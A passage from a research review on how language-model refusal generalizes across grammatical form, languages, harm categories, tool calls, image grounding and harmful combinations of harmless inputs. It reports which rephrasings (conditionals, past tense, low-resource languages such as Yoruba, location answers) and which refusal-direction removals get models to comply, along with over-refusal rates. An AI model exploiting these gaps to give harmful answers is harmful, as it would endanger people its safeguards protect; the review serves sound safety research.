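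The researchers also describe the mechanism as a "soft AND-gate", which is closer to their evidence. A graded mixture, in which harm and form each make refusal more likely, explains the results better than a strict requirement for both. A graded mixture also fits the model's mistakes on harmless requests. Gemma 2 2B refused harmful requests most reliably when they were commands or statements, and it refused harmless requests most often in the same two forms. It refused 25 of the 100 harmless commands and 30 of the harmless statements, but only 8 to 17 harmless requests in each of the other forms.

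The mixture could also explain why strengthening the imperative feature turned every harmful answer into a refusal but only about half of the harmless ones. The harmful requests already had a strong harm signal, so they needed less strengthening to trigger a refusal. Everyday requests have almost no harm signal, so phrasing them as commands makes little difference.

### Commands in the training data

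If grammatical form is a cue for refusal, the model must have learned it during training. Klerings and colleagues analysed the post-training data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Tülu 3, and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the dataset and training stage. About 96% to 97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

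This imbalance does not explain why commands would trigger refusal, because most commands in the data are ordinary requests with helpful answers. The relevant figure is the refusal rate for each form. Suppose a dataset has 870 commands and 130 questions, and 20 of each are refused. Then the refusal rate is about 2% for commands and 15% for questions. A model that relied on form would be more likely to refuse questions, the opposite of what the researchers found.

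The real proportions may be different, but the researchers report that commands and questions were more evenly balanced in the safety portions of the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 data than in the rest. They think the excess of commands elsewhere outweighs this balance, but they don't explain how that excess would make commands a cue for refusal. They also did not count conditionals, the form that weakened refusal most.

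In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which were released at several stages of training, the gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others.

### Changing the form of the safety examples

A retraining experiment tests the role of the data more directly. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of Tülu 3's supervised data. They reduced the safety examples to 1% of the mix to limit over-refusal. One version of the model had no safety examples, another had only commands, and a third had the same kind of examples rewritten in varied forms. The ASR@10 for each was:

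| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Training on refused commands taught the model to refuse commands, and some of this carried over to other forms. Although the safety examples contained no questions, the compliance rate for present-tense questions fell by 31 points. The rate for conditionals fell by only 5 points. Safety examples in varied forms reduced the rate for conditionals to 8%, which is strong evidence that the form of the safety examples affects which requests a model refuses.

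But the safety examples created only part of the gap. The model with no safety examples already gave harmful answers to 90% of conditionals and 38% of commands. It may have learned something about refusing commands from its pretraining text or from the ordinary examples, or it may have been worse at carrying out harmful commands than at answering the corresponding conditionals. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Safety training on commands alone widened the gap from 52 percentage points to 85.

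Varied examples also weakened the model's refusal of commands, for which the rate rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers suggest two reasons: the training included fewer refused commands, and most of the ordinary training data still consisted of commands with helpful answers. Commands were now the weakest form, so refusal still depended on form, though much less than before.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the retrained models becoming more likely to refuse anything that sounds harmful. Their scores on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions hardly changed or improved slightly, so they were not refusing everything. But those tests contain few requests that resemble harmful ones, and the researchers don't report how often the models refused JailbreakBench's harmless requests. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests, it often refused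 far more harmless requests too.

An older experiment suggests that commands are not inherently easier for models to refuse. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), models trained to refuse harmful questions did not reliably refuse harmful commands. Training on safety examples phrased as commands, or on a mix of commands and questions, worked better.

Adding more grammatical forms to the training data helps a model refuse harmful requests in those forms, but a model that followed a rule about harm should also refuse in forms its safety examples left out. The model trained on varied forms was not tested on new ones, because its safety examples and test requests covered the same eight forms. Leaving conditionals out of the varied examples and then testing on them would show whether training on several forms teaches a model to ignore form or only to refuse in the forms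 it was trained on.

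## Does refusal carry over to other languages, kinds of harm and tasks?

Refusal carries over well to most of the major languages researchers have tested, and partly to kinds of harm that safety training left out. It is much less reliable when a model responds with an action or a location instead of text.

A translation into Thai is a much harder test than a paraphrase for a model that relies on word matching, because a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words and the translation keeps almost none.

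### Training in English

An encouraging early result concerned toxic text rather than refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train several models on about 24,600 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to favour the non-toxic one. The models then wrote 25 continuations for each new prompt in a set covering 17 languages. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell after training from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

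Researchers found 36 neurons (individual units of the network) in mGPT that promoted toxic words in several languages. Training in English made these neurons less active in the other languages too. The more similarly mGPT represented a language's sentences and their English translations, the more toxicity fell in that language (a correlation of 0.73). Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

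A model can become less toxic just by making offensive words less likely, but refusal requires judging what the user is asking for. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little transfer from English to other languages when models were trained to refuse harmful instructions.

### Refusal in 14 languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested refusal itself. The researchers used Google Translate to put 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages, and measured how often three models complied. The results for six of the languages were:

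| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Gemma complied with less than 5% of the harmful requests in Thai, while a model that reacted only to English words would have complied with nearly all of them. This low rate is strong evidence against word matching if Gemma's refusal training was mostly in English. If Google also trained Gemma on refusals in Thai, the model could be matching Thai words.

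*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, because it includes models that got extra safety training only in high-resource languages, those with plenty of available text. After this training, the attack success rate on a multilingual version of the AdvBench harmful requests was 1.16% for Gemma 2 9B and 5.88% for Qwen3 8B. On another multilingual set, MultiJail, Qwen3's rate was 23.39%. Both models already had their developers' safety training, so the low rates can't be attributed entirely to the extra training.

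Models also seem to use the same mechanism to refuse in different languages. Removing a refusal direction computed from English requests made the models in the 14-language study comply far more often in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance, to around 90% or more. However, the shared mechanism could still have a different trigger in each language.

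### Why some languages have gaps

The researchers attribute the gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. For example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2 along the refusal direction. In English, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones average 0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the model refuses 97.7% of harmful requests. If harmful requests in another language average only 2.5 and nothing else changes, it refuses 69% of them. A random harmful request in that language would still score higher than a random harmless one 96% of the time, so a probe could distinguish the two quite well.

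*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found much the same pattern. In lower-resource languages, models refused fewer harmful requests, and those requests scored lower along a direction computed from high-resource languages. But harmful and harmless requests often remained easy to distinguish.

The measurements in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* only partly support its explanation that models refuse less in some languages because they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly. The researchers scored how cleanly the two kinds of request formed separate clusters in five languages. In Gemma, the languages with cleaner clusters were exactly those with more refusals. In Llama, German had the worst clusters (0.22) and Yoruba the second best (0.32), yet Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and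 82.9% in Yoruba. Yoruba also came second in Qwen. Poor clustering therefore can't be the main reason Llama and Qwen fail in Yoruba. As in the example above, it may matter more whether harmful requests score high enough to trigger a refusal.

The Yoruba figures may also overstate the danger. The classifier checked whether the model complied, not whether its answer was useful, so a muddled answer from a model that barely understands Yoruba could still count as compliance. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the problem is specific to Yoruba or affects low-resource languages in general.

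### Languages compared with tenses

Refusal can survive translation into German but not a change to the past tense. This may be because models represent a request similarly across languages but differently across tenses.

The toxicity study and the shared refusal directions give good support for the part about languages. There is little evidence for the part about tenses. If anything, the rough probe that Klerings and colleagues built is evidence against it, since it worked about equally well in every tense.

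Another explanation is that translation preserves the form of the request. An English command for step-by-step instructions is still a command in German. Rewording it as a question about the past changes its form and sometimes the kind of answer it calls for. Developers may also have trained their models on refusals in several languages but on very few refusals of past-tense requests.

A direct test would measure how much translating a request and changing its tense each shift its activations in the same model, and whether the larger shift comes with the larger drop in refusal. Transfer across languages is good evidence against pure word matching. But like other tests that keep the meaning of a request, it doesn't favour a rule over similarity of meaning.

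### Training on one kind of harm

Leaving a whole kind of harm out of training is a better way to separate those two accounts. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many kinds of harm in some training sets, and only harassment or only illegal acts in others.

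A larger model wrote the safe responses, following one of four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories (consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics), and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. The ranges below cover all four.

| Harmful requests in training | Harmful answers, chemical and biological requests | Harmful answers, misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|
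| None | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Harassment only | 32–44% | 9–52% |
| Illegal acts only | 5–14% | 13–29% |
| Many kinds | 8–14% | 3–24% |

The researchers removed requests involving weapons from the harassment examples, and checked that none of the illegal-acts examples involved misinformation. The cleanest tests are therefore training on harassment and testing on chemical and biological requests, and training on illegal acts and testing on misinformation. In both, training on one kind of harm prevented more than half of the harmful answers about the other.

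This is hard to explain by similarity of meaning, unless the model treats bullying someone and making a poison as similar. But training on many kinds of harm beat harassment-only training by 18 to 36 percentage points on chemical and biological requests, depending on the principles. If harassment examples had taught the model a general rule about harm, it should have gained little from examples of other harms.

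The safety test contained only harmful requests, so some of the improvement could come from refusing anything that sounds alarming, as may have happened in *Safety for Whom?*

The wording of the safe responses also seems to affect how well refusal carries over. Among models trained on the same harassment requests, the one trained with virtue-based responses gave harmful answers to 9% of misinformation requests, compared with 52% for the one trained with subordinate responses. Because the training requests were identical, their resemblance to the misinformation requests can't explain this gap, though chance differences between training runs may account for part of it.

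Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that fine-tuning selects one. One result supporting this is that models trained on consequentialist responses about a single kind of harm also agreed more with utilitarian statements than models trained on duty-based responses did. If so, a model could refuse new kinds of harm without having learned a rule from its refusal examples. The examples would select a character, and the model would already have learned in pretraining what such a character refuses.

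### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Different kinds of harm also have something in common inside the network. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models use to write harmful answers. They collected such answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and scored each weight $W$ by

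$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the harmful answers, which is lower the more probable the model finds them. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. A negative score therefore means that the model would be less likely to give the harmful answers without that weight. The researchers pruned the weights with the most negative scores, meaning that they set them to zero, but spared any that were important for ordinary tasks.

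Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers even when the researchers bypassed the model's refusals. Pruning weights chosen from answers about malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. For each of these tests, the researchers left out training requests that overlapped with the tested category.

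This doesn't show that refusal works the same way for every kind of harm. The pruned models could still refuse, and pruning the weights behind refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. A model could use one mechanism to write all its harmful answers and still handle refusal separately for different kinds of harm.

The study suggests that safety training can have effects across categories. The weights for harmful answers were easier to separate from those for ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions. In Olmo 3 7B, the researchers could impair harmful answers without relying on refusal, but only from the DPO stage onward. DPO also changes much else about a model, so the safety examples may not be the cause.

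It is also unclear whether the categories share a concept of harm or something broader. The pruned models became more reluctant to give harmless financial advice, so some of the removed weights may support answering sensitive requests in general.

### Calling a tool

Many models can now call tools, which means writing a structured command that other software carries out. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave models a tool for fetching web pages, along with the address of a page relevant to a harmful request. The model had to use the page either to fulfil that request or just to write a summary. For three closed models from 2025, the results were:

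| Model | Fetched page for harmful request | Fetched page to summarize it | Harmful answers after fetching for harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 98.6% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 93.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 94.6% | 36.5% |

Fetching a page isn't harmful, and a careful model might read it before deciding whether to help. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page and then gave a harmful answer for only about 8% of the harmful requests. But a call to a tool that sends a message or makes a payment could itself do harm. A written refusal doesn't guarantee that the model did nothing, since in seven open models, 33.6% of the tool calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

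The researchers also tested which part of a request prevents a call. They took 147 requests that each contained a harmful topic, a requested operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a detail (such as "step by step"), and neutralized or removed these parts in every combination. In the open models, the operation reduced calls by 19 percentage points on average, the topic by 8 and the detail by 7. The operation also had the largest effect in all three closed models.

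In two of the closed models, the topic, operation and detail had a much larger effect together than separately. GPT-4.1 fetched the page every time when all three were neutral or missing. Restoring only the topic lowered that rate by 2 percentage points, only the operation by 11, and only the detail by 1, but restoring all three lowered it by 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini did not.

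This could mean that the models were judging the whole request. However, a model that only adds up a score for each part could behave the same way if no single part crosses its threshold. Also, only the complete version repeated the original benchmark request word for word, and the models may have seen that request in training.

To test whether refusal training carries over to tools, Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. None of these examples involved tools. In three of the seven models, calls for new harmful requests fell substantially while the models still fetched nearly every page they only had to summarize:

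| Model | Calls for harmful requests, before | After | Calls for summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, also made fewer harmful calls (28.0%, down from 64.2%), but its calls for summaries fell to 80.7%. The other three models reveal little about refusal, because two stopped calling the tool at all and one repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model had only one training run, and a request for a summary is easy to distinguish from a harmful one. The experiment therefore shows that written refusals can carry over to tool calls, but not how selectively or how often they do so.

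### Locating objects in images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can often point to an object by giving its coordinates. A robot or a program that controls a computer can then act on them. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images, some of them harmful only because of how the image and text combine. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location. On average, five models refused as follows:

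| Kind of request | Refused, answer in words | Refused, location |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical safety | 43.8% | 12.7% |

All five models refused less often when asked for a location. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most, the refusal rate on physical safety fell from 86.0% to 39.6%.

The answer format may explain some of the gap. A model asked which person in a picture uses drugs can write that the picture contains no evidence either way, but it can't express that by drawing a box around someone. When the researchers told four models that they could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates, Claude's refusal rate on physical safety requests rose to 73.2%, but the other three models stayed below 40% on every kind of request.

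Failure to recognize a problem doesn't fully explain the gap either. One of the models, VisionReasoner 7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the location requests involving social bias, yet it gave a location for over 99% of them.

The researchers then fine-tuned another of the models, Qwen3-VL 8B, with refusals in different formats:

| Format of refused requests in training | Direct harm, words | Direct harm, location | Physical safety, words | Physical safety, location |
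|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.0% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| Words only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 63.4% | 3.0% |
| Location only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 84.8% | 71.3% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 79.9% | 68.9% |

Refusal did not carry over at all from requests for words to requests for locations. The training data may have prevented this, because it included about 1,500 ordinary location requests, all with answers, to preserve the model's ability to locate things. A model that treats location requests as one group would minimize its loss on this data by never refusing them. The tool study's fine-tuning data had no tool calls, so it didn't teach the models to always answer such requests. This could be why refusal carried over in some of its models, although the study also used 80 refusals, compared with 20 in the words-only version here.

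Training on refused location requests carried over to answers in words, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that look risky, from 15.3% before fine-tuning to 55.0%. When the model was trained on both formats, with harmless examples in each, the rate was 24.7%.

None of these versions was trained on physical-safety examples. The model therefore learned to refuse a new kind of harm in a familiar format much more readily than a familiar kind of harm in a new format. Transfer to physical safety was uneven, though. After training on both formats, the model refused 97.2% of location requests that would endanger people, but only 64.0% of those that would damage property and 59.0% of those that would damage the robot. A rule against all three would have produced more even results, but the model may also have learned that property damage is less serious.

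### How far refusal transferred

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | How far refusal transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* | Language | Meaning and form of the request | Models refused 71–99% in 12 languages besides English, and 17–43% in Yoruba; the training languages are unknown |
| Del Pinal and colleagues | Kind of harm | Language and text format | Harmful answers fell from 98% to 32–44% (harassment to chemical and biological), and from 91% to 13–29% (illegal acts to misinformation) |
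| Nawal and colleagues | Written answer to tool call | Broad range of harms, with new requests | Harmful calls fell by 20–62 points in three of seven models that kept using the tool normally |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Answer in words to location | Kinds of harm, for direct harm and social bias | None; refusal of location requests fell slightly |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Location to answer in words | Kinds of harm, for direct harm and social bias | Refusal rose from 78% to 96% on direct harm, but over-refusal rose to 55% |
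| Shayegani and colleagues | Kind of harm, to physical safety | Location format | Refusal rose from 5% to 69% after training on both formats, less for property and robots than for people |

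## Do models refuse when harm arises only from a combination of harmless parts?

Models miss harm that arises only from a combination of harmless parts much more often than harm that is visible in one part of a request. The strongest models catch most harmful combinations when asked to look for them, but in ordinary use they have to notice the harm unprompted.

Suppose a user sends a photo and asks, "Can I put my hands on this to warm them?" The model can say yes if the photo shows a radiator, but it should warn the user if the photo shows a campfire. The question and the campfire photo are each harmless, so a model that checks them separately will find no sign of harm. To recognize the danger, it has to work out what the user would be doing, which makes such pairs the most direct test of whether a model combines the parts of a request. Because the right response is often a warning, studies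 usually count warnings as safe, like refusals.

A model could still pass by adding up weak cues. Suppose the campfire scores 1 point and the radiator 0, while the question about hands scores 1 and "What is this?" scores 0. A model that objects above 1.5 points would get all four combinations right without using any information about what fire does to hands. Adding failed in the pills example because the right response to each verb reversed when the person changed. Most of the tests below lack this reversal, so they can rule out a model that relies on one part but not one that adds up cues.

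### How researchers build the tests

Pictures paired with text give the cleanest cases, because people can judge each part separately. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a set of 269 such pairs. People wrote 167, and GPT-4o drafted the other 102 for people to edit. The pictures could not contain violence or other explicit harm, and the text could not encourage anything illegal or dangerous. For the questions GPT-4o drafted, the researchers also had a model answer the text alone, and discarded any that a second model then judged unsafe. The safety filters of GPT-4V and Gemini passed about 95% and 96% of the finished inputs.

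In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) checked the parts more systematically. They collected 8,187 pairs of real photos and text, and three annotators rated the photo alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Of the 27 possible patterns of ratings, 17 occurred. The most relevant pattern here is a safe photo and safe text that make an unsafe pair. No photo appears twice, so the dataset has no harmless pair that shares a photo with a harmful one.

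MuPHI includes harmless twins of harmful memes. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, built it from an earlier dataset of picture descriptions and captions that were each meant to be harmless on their own. They generated the pictures, printed the captions on them, and made harmless versions by printing a different caption on the same picture. For example, a picture of someone eating with chopsticks is harmful with "strange food tastes" and harmless with "lunch break". The dataset has 659 harmful and 971 harmless memes. Two annotators reviewed each meme as a whole, so the claim that the parts are harmless rests mainly on the design of the earlier dataset.

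### Scores on parts and on combinations

On SIUO's human-written pairs, GPT-4V responded safely 53% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models tested in 2024 did so less than half the time. Newer open models have not clearly done better. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports safe responses to about 53% of SIUO's pairs for Qwen3-VL 8B and 31% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL responded safely to only 46%. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm and 53.3% when the harm depended on the picture.

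In VLSU, models classify pairs of photos and text instead of responding to them. Five models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the photo, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when two safe parts made an unsafe pair. A model that always gave each pair the worse of its two parts' ratings would score 100% on the first kind of pair and 0% on the second. The five models scored above 0% on the second kind, either because they sometimes combined the parts or because they sometimes mistook a safe part for an unsafe one.

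The drop could come from misjudging the parts rather than from failing to combine them. Across all the patterns, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 72% of photos, 81% of texts and 65% of pairs correctly. If its errors on photos and texts were independent, it would get both parts right 58% of the time (0.72 × 0.81), which is lower than its 65% on pairs.

A more direct measure is how often a model judges both parts correctly but misjudges the pair. Palaskar and colleagues found that such cases made up 34% of errors on pairs. In the rest, the model had misjudged at least one part. The 34% also includes milder mistakes, such as calling a borderline pair safe.

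On MuPHI, GPT-5.5 did far better than the six open models, which called most memes harmful. Saha and colleagues tested the models on 48 harmful and 48 harmless memes. The open models caught between 87.5% and 97.8% of the harmful memes but cleared only 15% to 48% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.5 caught 73% and cleared 90%. A test with only harmful memes would therefore have ranked the open models above GPT-5.5. They may have called so many memes harmful partly because the prompt described them as experts in implicit harm and asked them to explain how the harm arose.

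The open models scored an average of 17.5 points higher on macro-F1, which averages performance on the harmful and harmless classes, when told to describe a meme's picture and text separately before judging them together. The same instruction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 81.1 to 77.7 because the model missed more of the harmful memes.

### Seeing, binding and acting

To respond safely, a model must recognize what is in the picture and the text, judge from both together what would happen, and act on that judgment by refusing or warning. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed.

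To find where the models failed, Saha and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to compare each model's explanations with ones that people had checked and corrected. The open models usually described the picture and the text well, with at least 87.5% of explanations getting a good mark for each. They did worse at connecting the two (as low as 69.8%) and worst at identifying why the combination was or wasn't harmful (52.1% to 76.0%). One model correctly described a machine with banknotes coming out of it and the caption "look like a million bucks", but treated the caption as an ordinary idiom and missed the suggestion of counterfeiting.

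These scores support the view that combining a meme's parts is harder for models than recognizing them, but they don't distinguish missing real harm from reporting harm in a harmless meme. Both errors lower the same score, because the reference explanation for a harmless meme is that it contains no harm. Since the open models called most harmless memes harmful, false reports of harm may account for much of the gap.

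Xiao and colleagues sorted 200 of Qwen3-VL 8B's unsafe answers by hand. Half came from SIUO and half from a set in which the picture itself was unsafe. In 37%, the answer gave no sign that the model had noticed the important detail. For example, one SIUO user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, but the picture suggests that the friend can't use both. The model wrote an ordinary invitation. In the other 63%, the model responded to the detail but raised no concern, as when it wrote an enthusiastic post about eating a thousand burgers in a day. This larger group could include both failures of binding and failures to act, because a model may recognize a danger without mentioning it. The vision model that located the object even though its written reasoning favoured refusing clearly failed to act on that reasoning.

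Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, examined the internals of three open models for a judgment about whether a combination of parts is safe. They wrote 57 pairs of requests that share a picture and differ by one word, such as whether the user can stand "behind" or "beyond" a railing. Another 60 pairs share a question and differ in part of the picture, such as a question about serving a dish to a person with a peanut allergy. Two annotators had to agree that every part was harmless alone. When asked whether each combination was safe, the models got both members right in only 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 pairs with differing pictures, compared with about 15 expected from random guessing.

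For the pairs that a model got right, the researchers copied activations from the safe version into the unsafe one and checked whether the verdict changed. In earlier layers, copying the activations for the part that differed had a large effect. In later layers, the relevant information had moved to the last token of the input, and copying that token's activations changed the verdict instead. The switch came about 55% to 70% of the way through each model.

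At that point, a simple readout of the last token predicted the models' own verdicts on the picture pairs with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.995. It predicted the correct labels with an AUC of only 0.75 to 0.82, even in later layers, so when a model was wrong, this signal was usually wrong too. In the studies of plain harmful requests, by contrast, a model's harm signal often remained after refusal had failed. This difference suggests that many failures on combinations happen before the model has formed a correct judgment, although one might exist in a part of the model that the readout didn't cover.

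There is also evidence that models can handle harmful combinations more safely by using representations they already have. Xiao and colleagues compared a model's activations on harmful text that it refused with its activations on harmful combinations that it answered, and used the difference as a steering direction. They then adjusted the direction to affect answers to harmless visual questions as little as possible. Adding it to the model's activations cut unsafe answers on SIUO from 46.7% to 19.8% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70% and from 34% to 61%, respectively, so the models weren't simply refusing everything.

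Steering didn't change the models' weights, which suggests that the models could already recognize many of these dangers. But the harmless questions came from a general test of visual ability and weren't chosen to resemble the harmful ones. The steered model might also become wary of similar but harmless questions, such as what wood to put on a campfire.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict

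If binding is the weak point, rewarding it directly might help. Saha and colleagues tried this with a method they call CHIL. They first trained a model to label memes as harmful or harmless, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.4\,c\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ runs from 0 to 1, and $c$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0.25 if not. A correct verdict with perfect reasoning therefore earns 1.4, and a wrong verdict with equally good marks for reasoning earns −0.9. A small language model grades the reasoning. It checks whether the explanation links a specific thing in the picture to a specific piece of the text, sticks to the evidence it has described, and supports its own verdict. The grader never sees the picture, so it can't tell whether that evidence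 is really there.

Compared with training on labels alone, CHIL improved performance on unfamiliar datasets in all 27 tests that used MuPHI or either of two sets of COVID and political memes for training. The average gain was 2.5 points of macro-F1. When the researchers trained on Facebook's Hateful Memes instead, CHIL did worse than training on labels alone in 7 of 9 such tests. They suspect that inconsistent labels in that dataset caused the drop.

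However, CHIL adds both reinforcement learning and the reward for reasoning, and the gain on unfamiliar data seems to come from the reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained three models on MuPHI with and without the reward for reasoning, adding it changed the average score on other meme datasets by −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points, all within the normal variation between runs. Rewarding correct binding did improve the models' explanations of their verdicts, raising marks for identifying the source of the harm by 0.10 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 3.

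The reward for reasoning mattered more when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on COVID memes and tested it on other COVID memes. The model scored 77.0 with the reward and 55.0 without it. It had already scored 74.2 after training on labels alone, though, so the reward mostly prevented reinforcement learning from making the model worse.

### Harmless pictures that are unsafe together

Harm can also arise from several pictures without any text. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, assembled 1,434 sets of pictures that are harmless one at a time but convey something harmful as a set, and the same number of safe sets. The safe sets show whether a model invents a sinister story whenever it sees several pictures together. The researchers also trained their own detector, MiShield, starting from Qwen3-VL 8B. On 287 harmful and 287 safe sets that they kept out of training,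 the results included:

| Model | Harmful sets caught | Safe sets cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 16.4% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.0% | 96.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% | 80.7% |
| MiShield 8B | 92.0% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of the harmful sets than any other model, but it also flagged a third of the safe ones. GPT-5.4 missed more harmful sets but flagged fewer safe ones, and it was slightly more accurate overall. The three closed models also helped to check the labels, which may have raised their scores a little. The moderation tool accepts only one picture at a time, so the researchers had to join each set into a single picture, which may have lowered the tool's score.

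MiShield's results show that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to do well on this test, but they don't show that it learned to combine pictures in general. Lv and colleagues also tested it on two datasets of single pictures, where it scored 77.9% and 83.3%, about level with the much larger closed models. These scores show that MiShield can still judge one picture at a time. Testing whether it can combine pictures in general would require new sets of pictures, preferably about kinds of harm absent from its training data.

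### Shortcuts around combination

MiShield's training data may also contain a cue unrelated to harm. Image generators made most of the harmful sets, while the researchers describe the safe sets only as collected and then checked. If the safe sets contain more real photos, a model could learn to associate an artificial look with harm.

MuPHI has a similar weakness. A language model instructed to produce positive phrases wrote most of its harmless captions, so a model trained on it could learn to treat cheerful captions as safe. One model trained on MuPHI's labels scored 91.6 on new MuPHI memes but averaged 59.6 on three other datasets. That drop is consistent with the model relying on tone, but the other datasets also cover different subjects, which could explain it too.

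Sometimes one part alone shows whether the combination is harmful. *VLSBench* (2024) found that in several older tests the text already revealed the danger in the picture, and that ordinary fine-tuning on text was enough to do well on them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited five public test sets and found that the picture alone helped predict the answer in all of them. On two, probes without access to the question could rank new pictures by danger with an AUC of about 0.88 to 0.90.

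Using the same picture for a harmless and a harmful request removes that shortcut but creates another, because the text alone can distinguish the requests. With a blank grey image in place of the picture, a probe still separated the two kinds of request with an AUC of 0.96. One pair in the railing study has this problem, since asking whether to plug a finger in somewhere is alarming whatever the picture shows.

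Zhang and colleagues therefore used 600 groups, each pairing both a safe scene and a hazardous one with the same two requests, one to do something and one for a description. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmful only if the food in the picture is spoiled, while asking for a description of the dish is always harmless. A probe that uses only the picture or only the text can identify the harmful combination in at most half the groups. Probes on the combined activations identified it in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL 8B and 93.0% for a smaller model, SmolVLM2.

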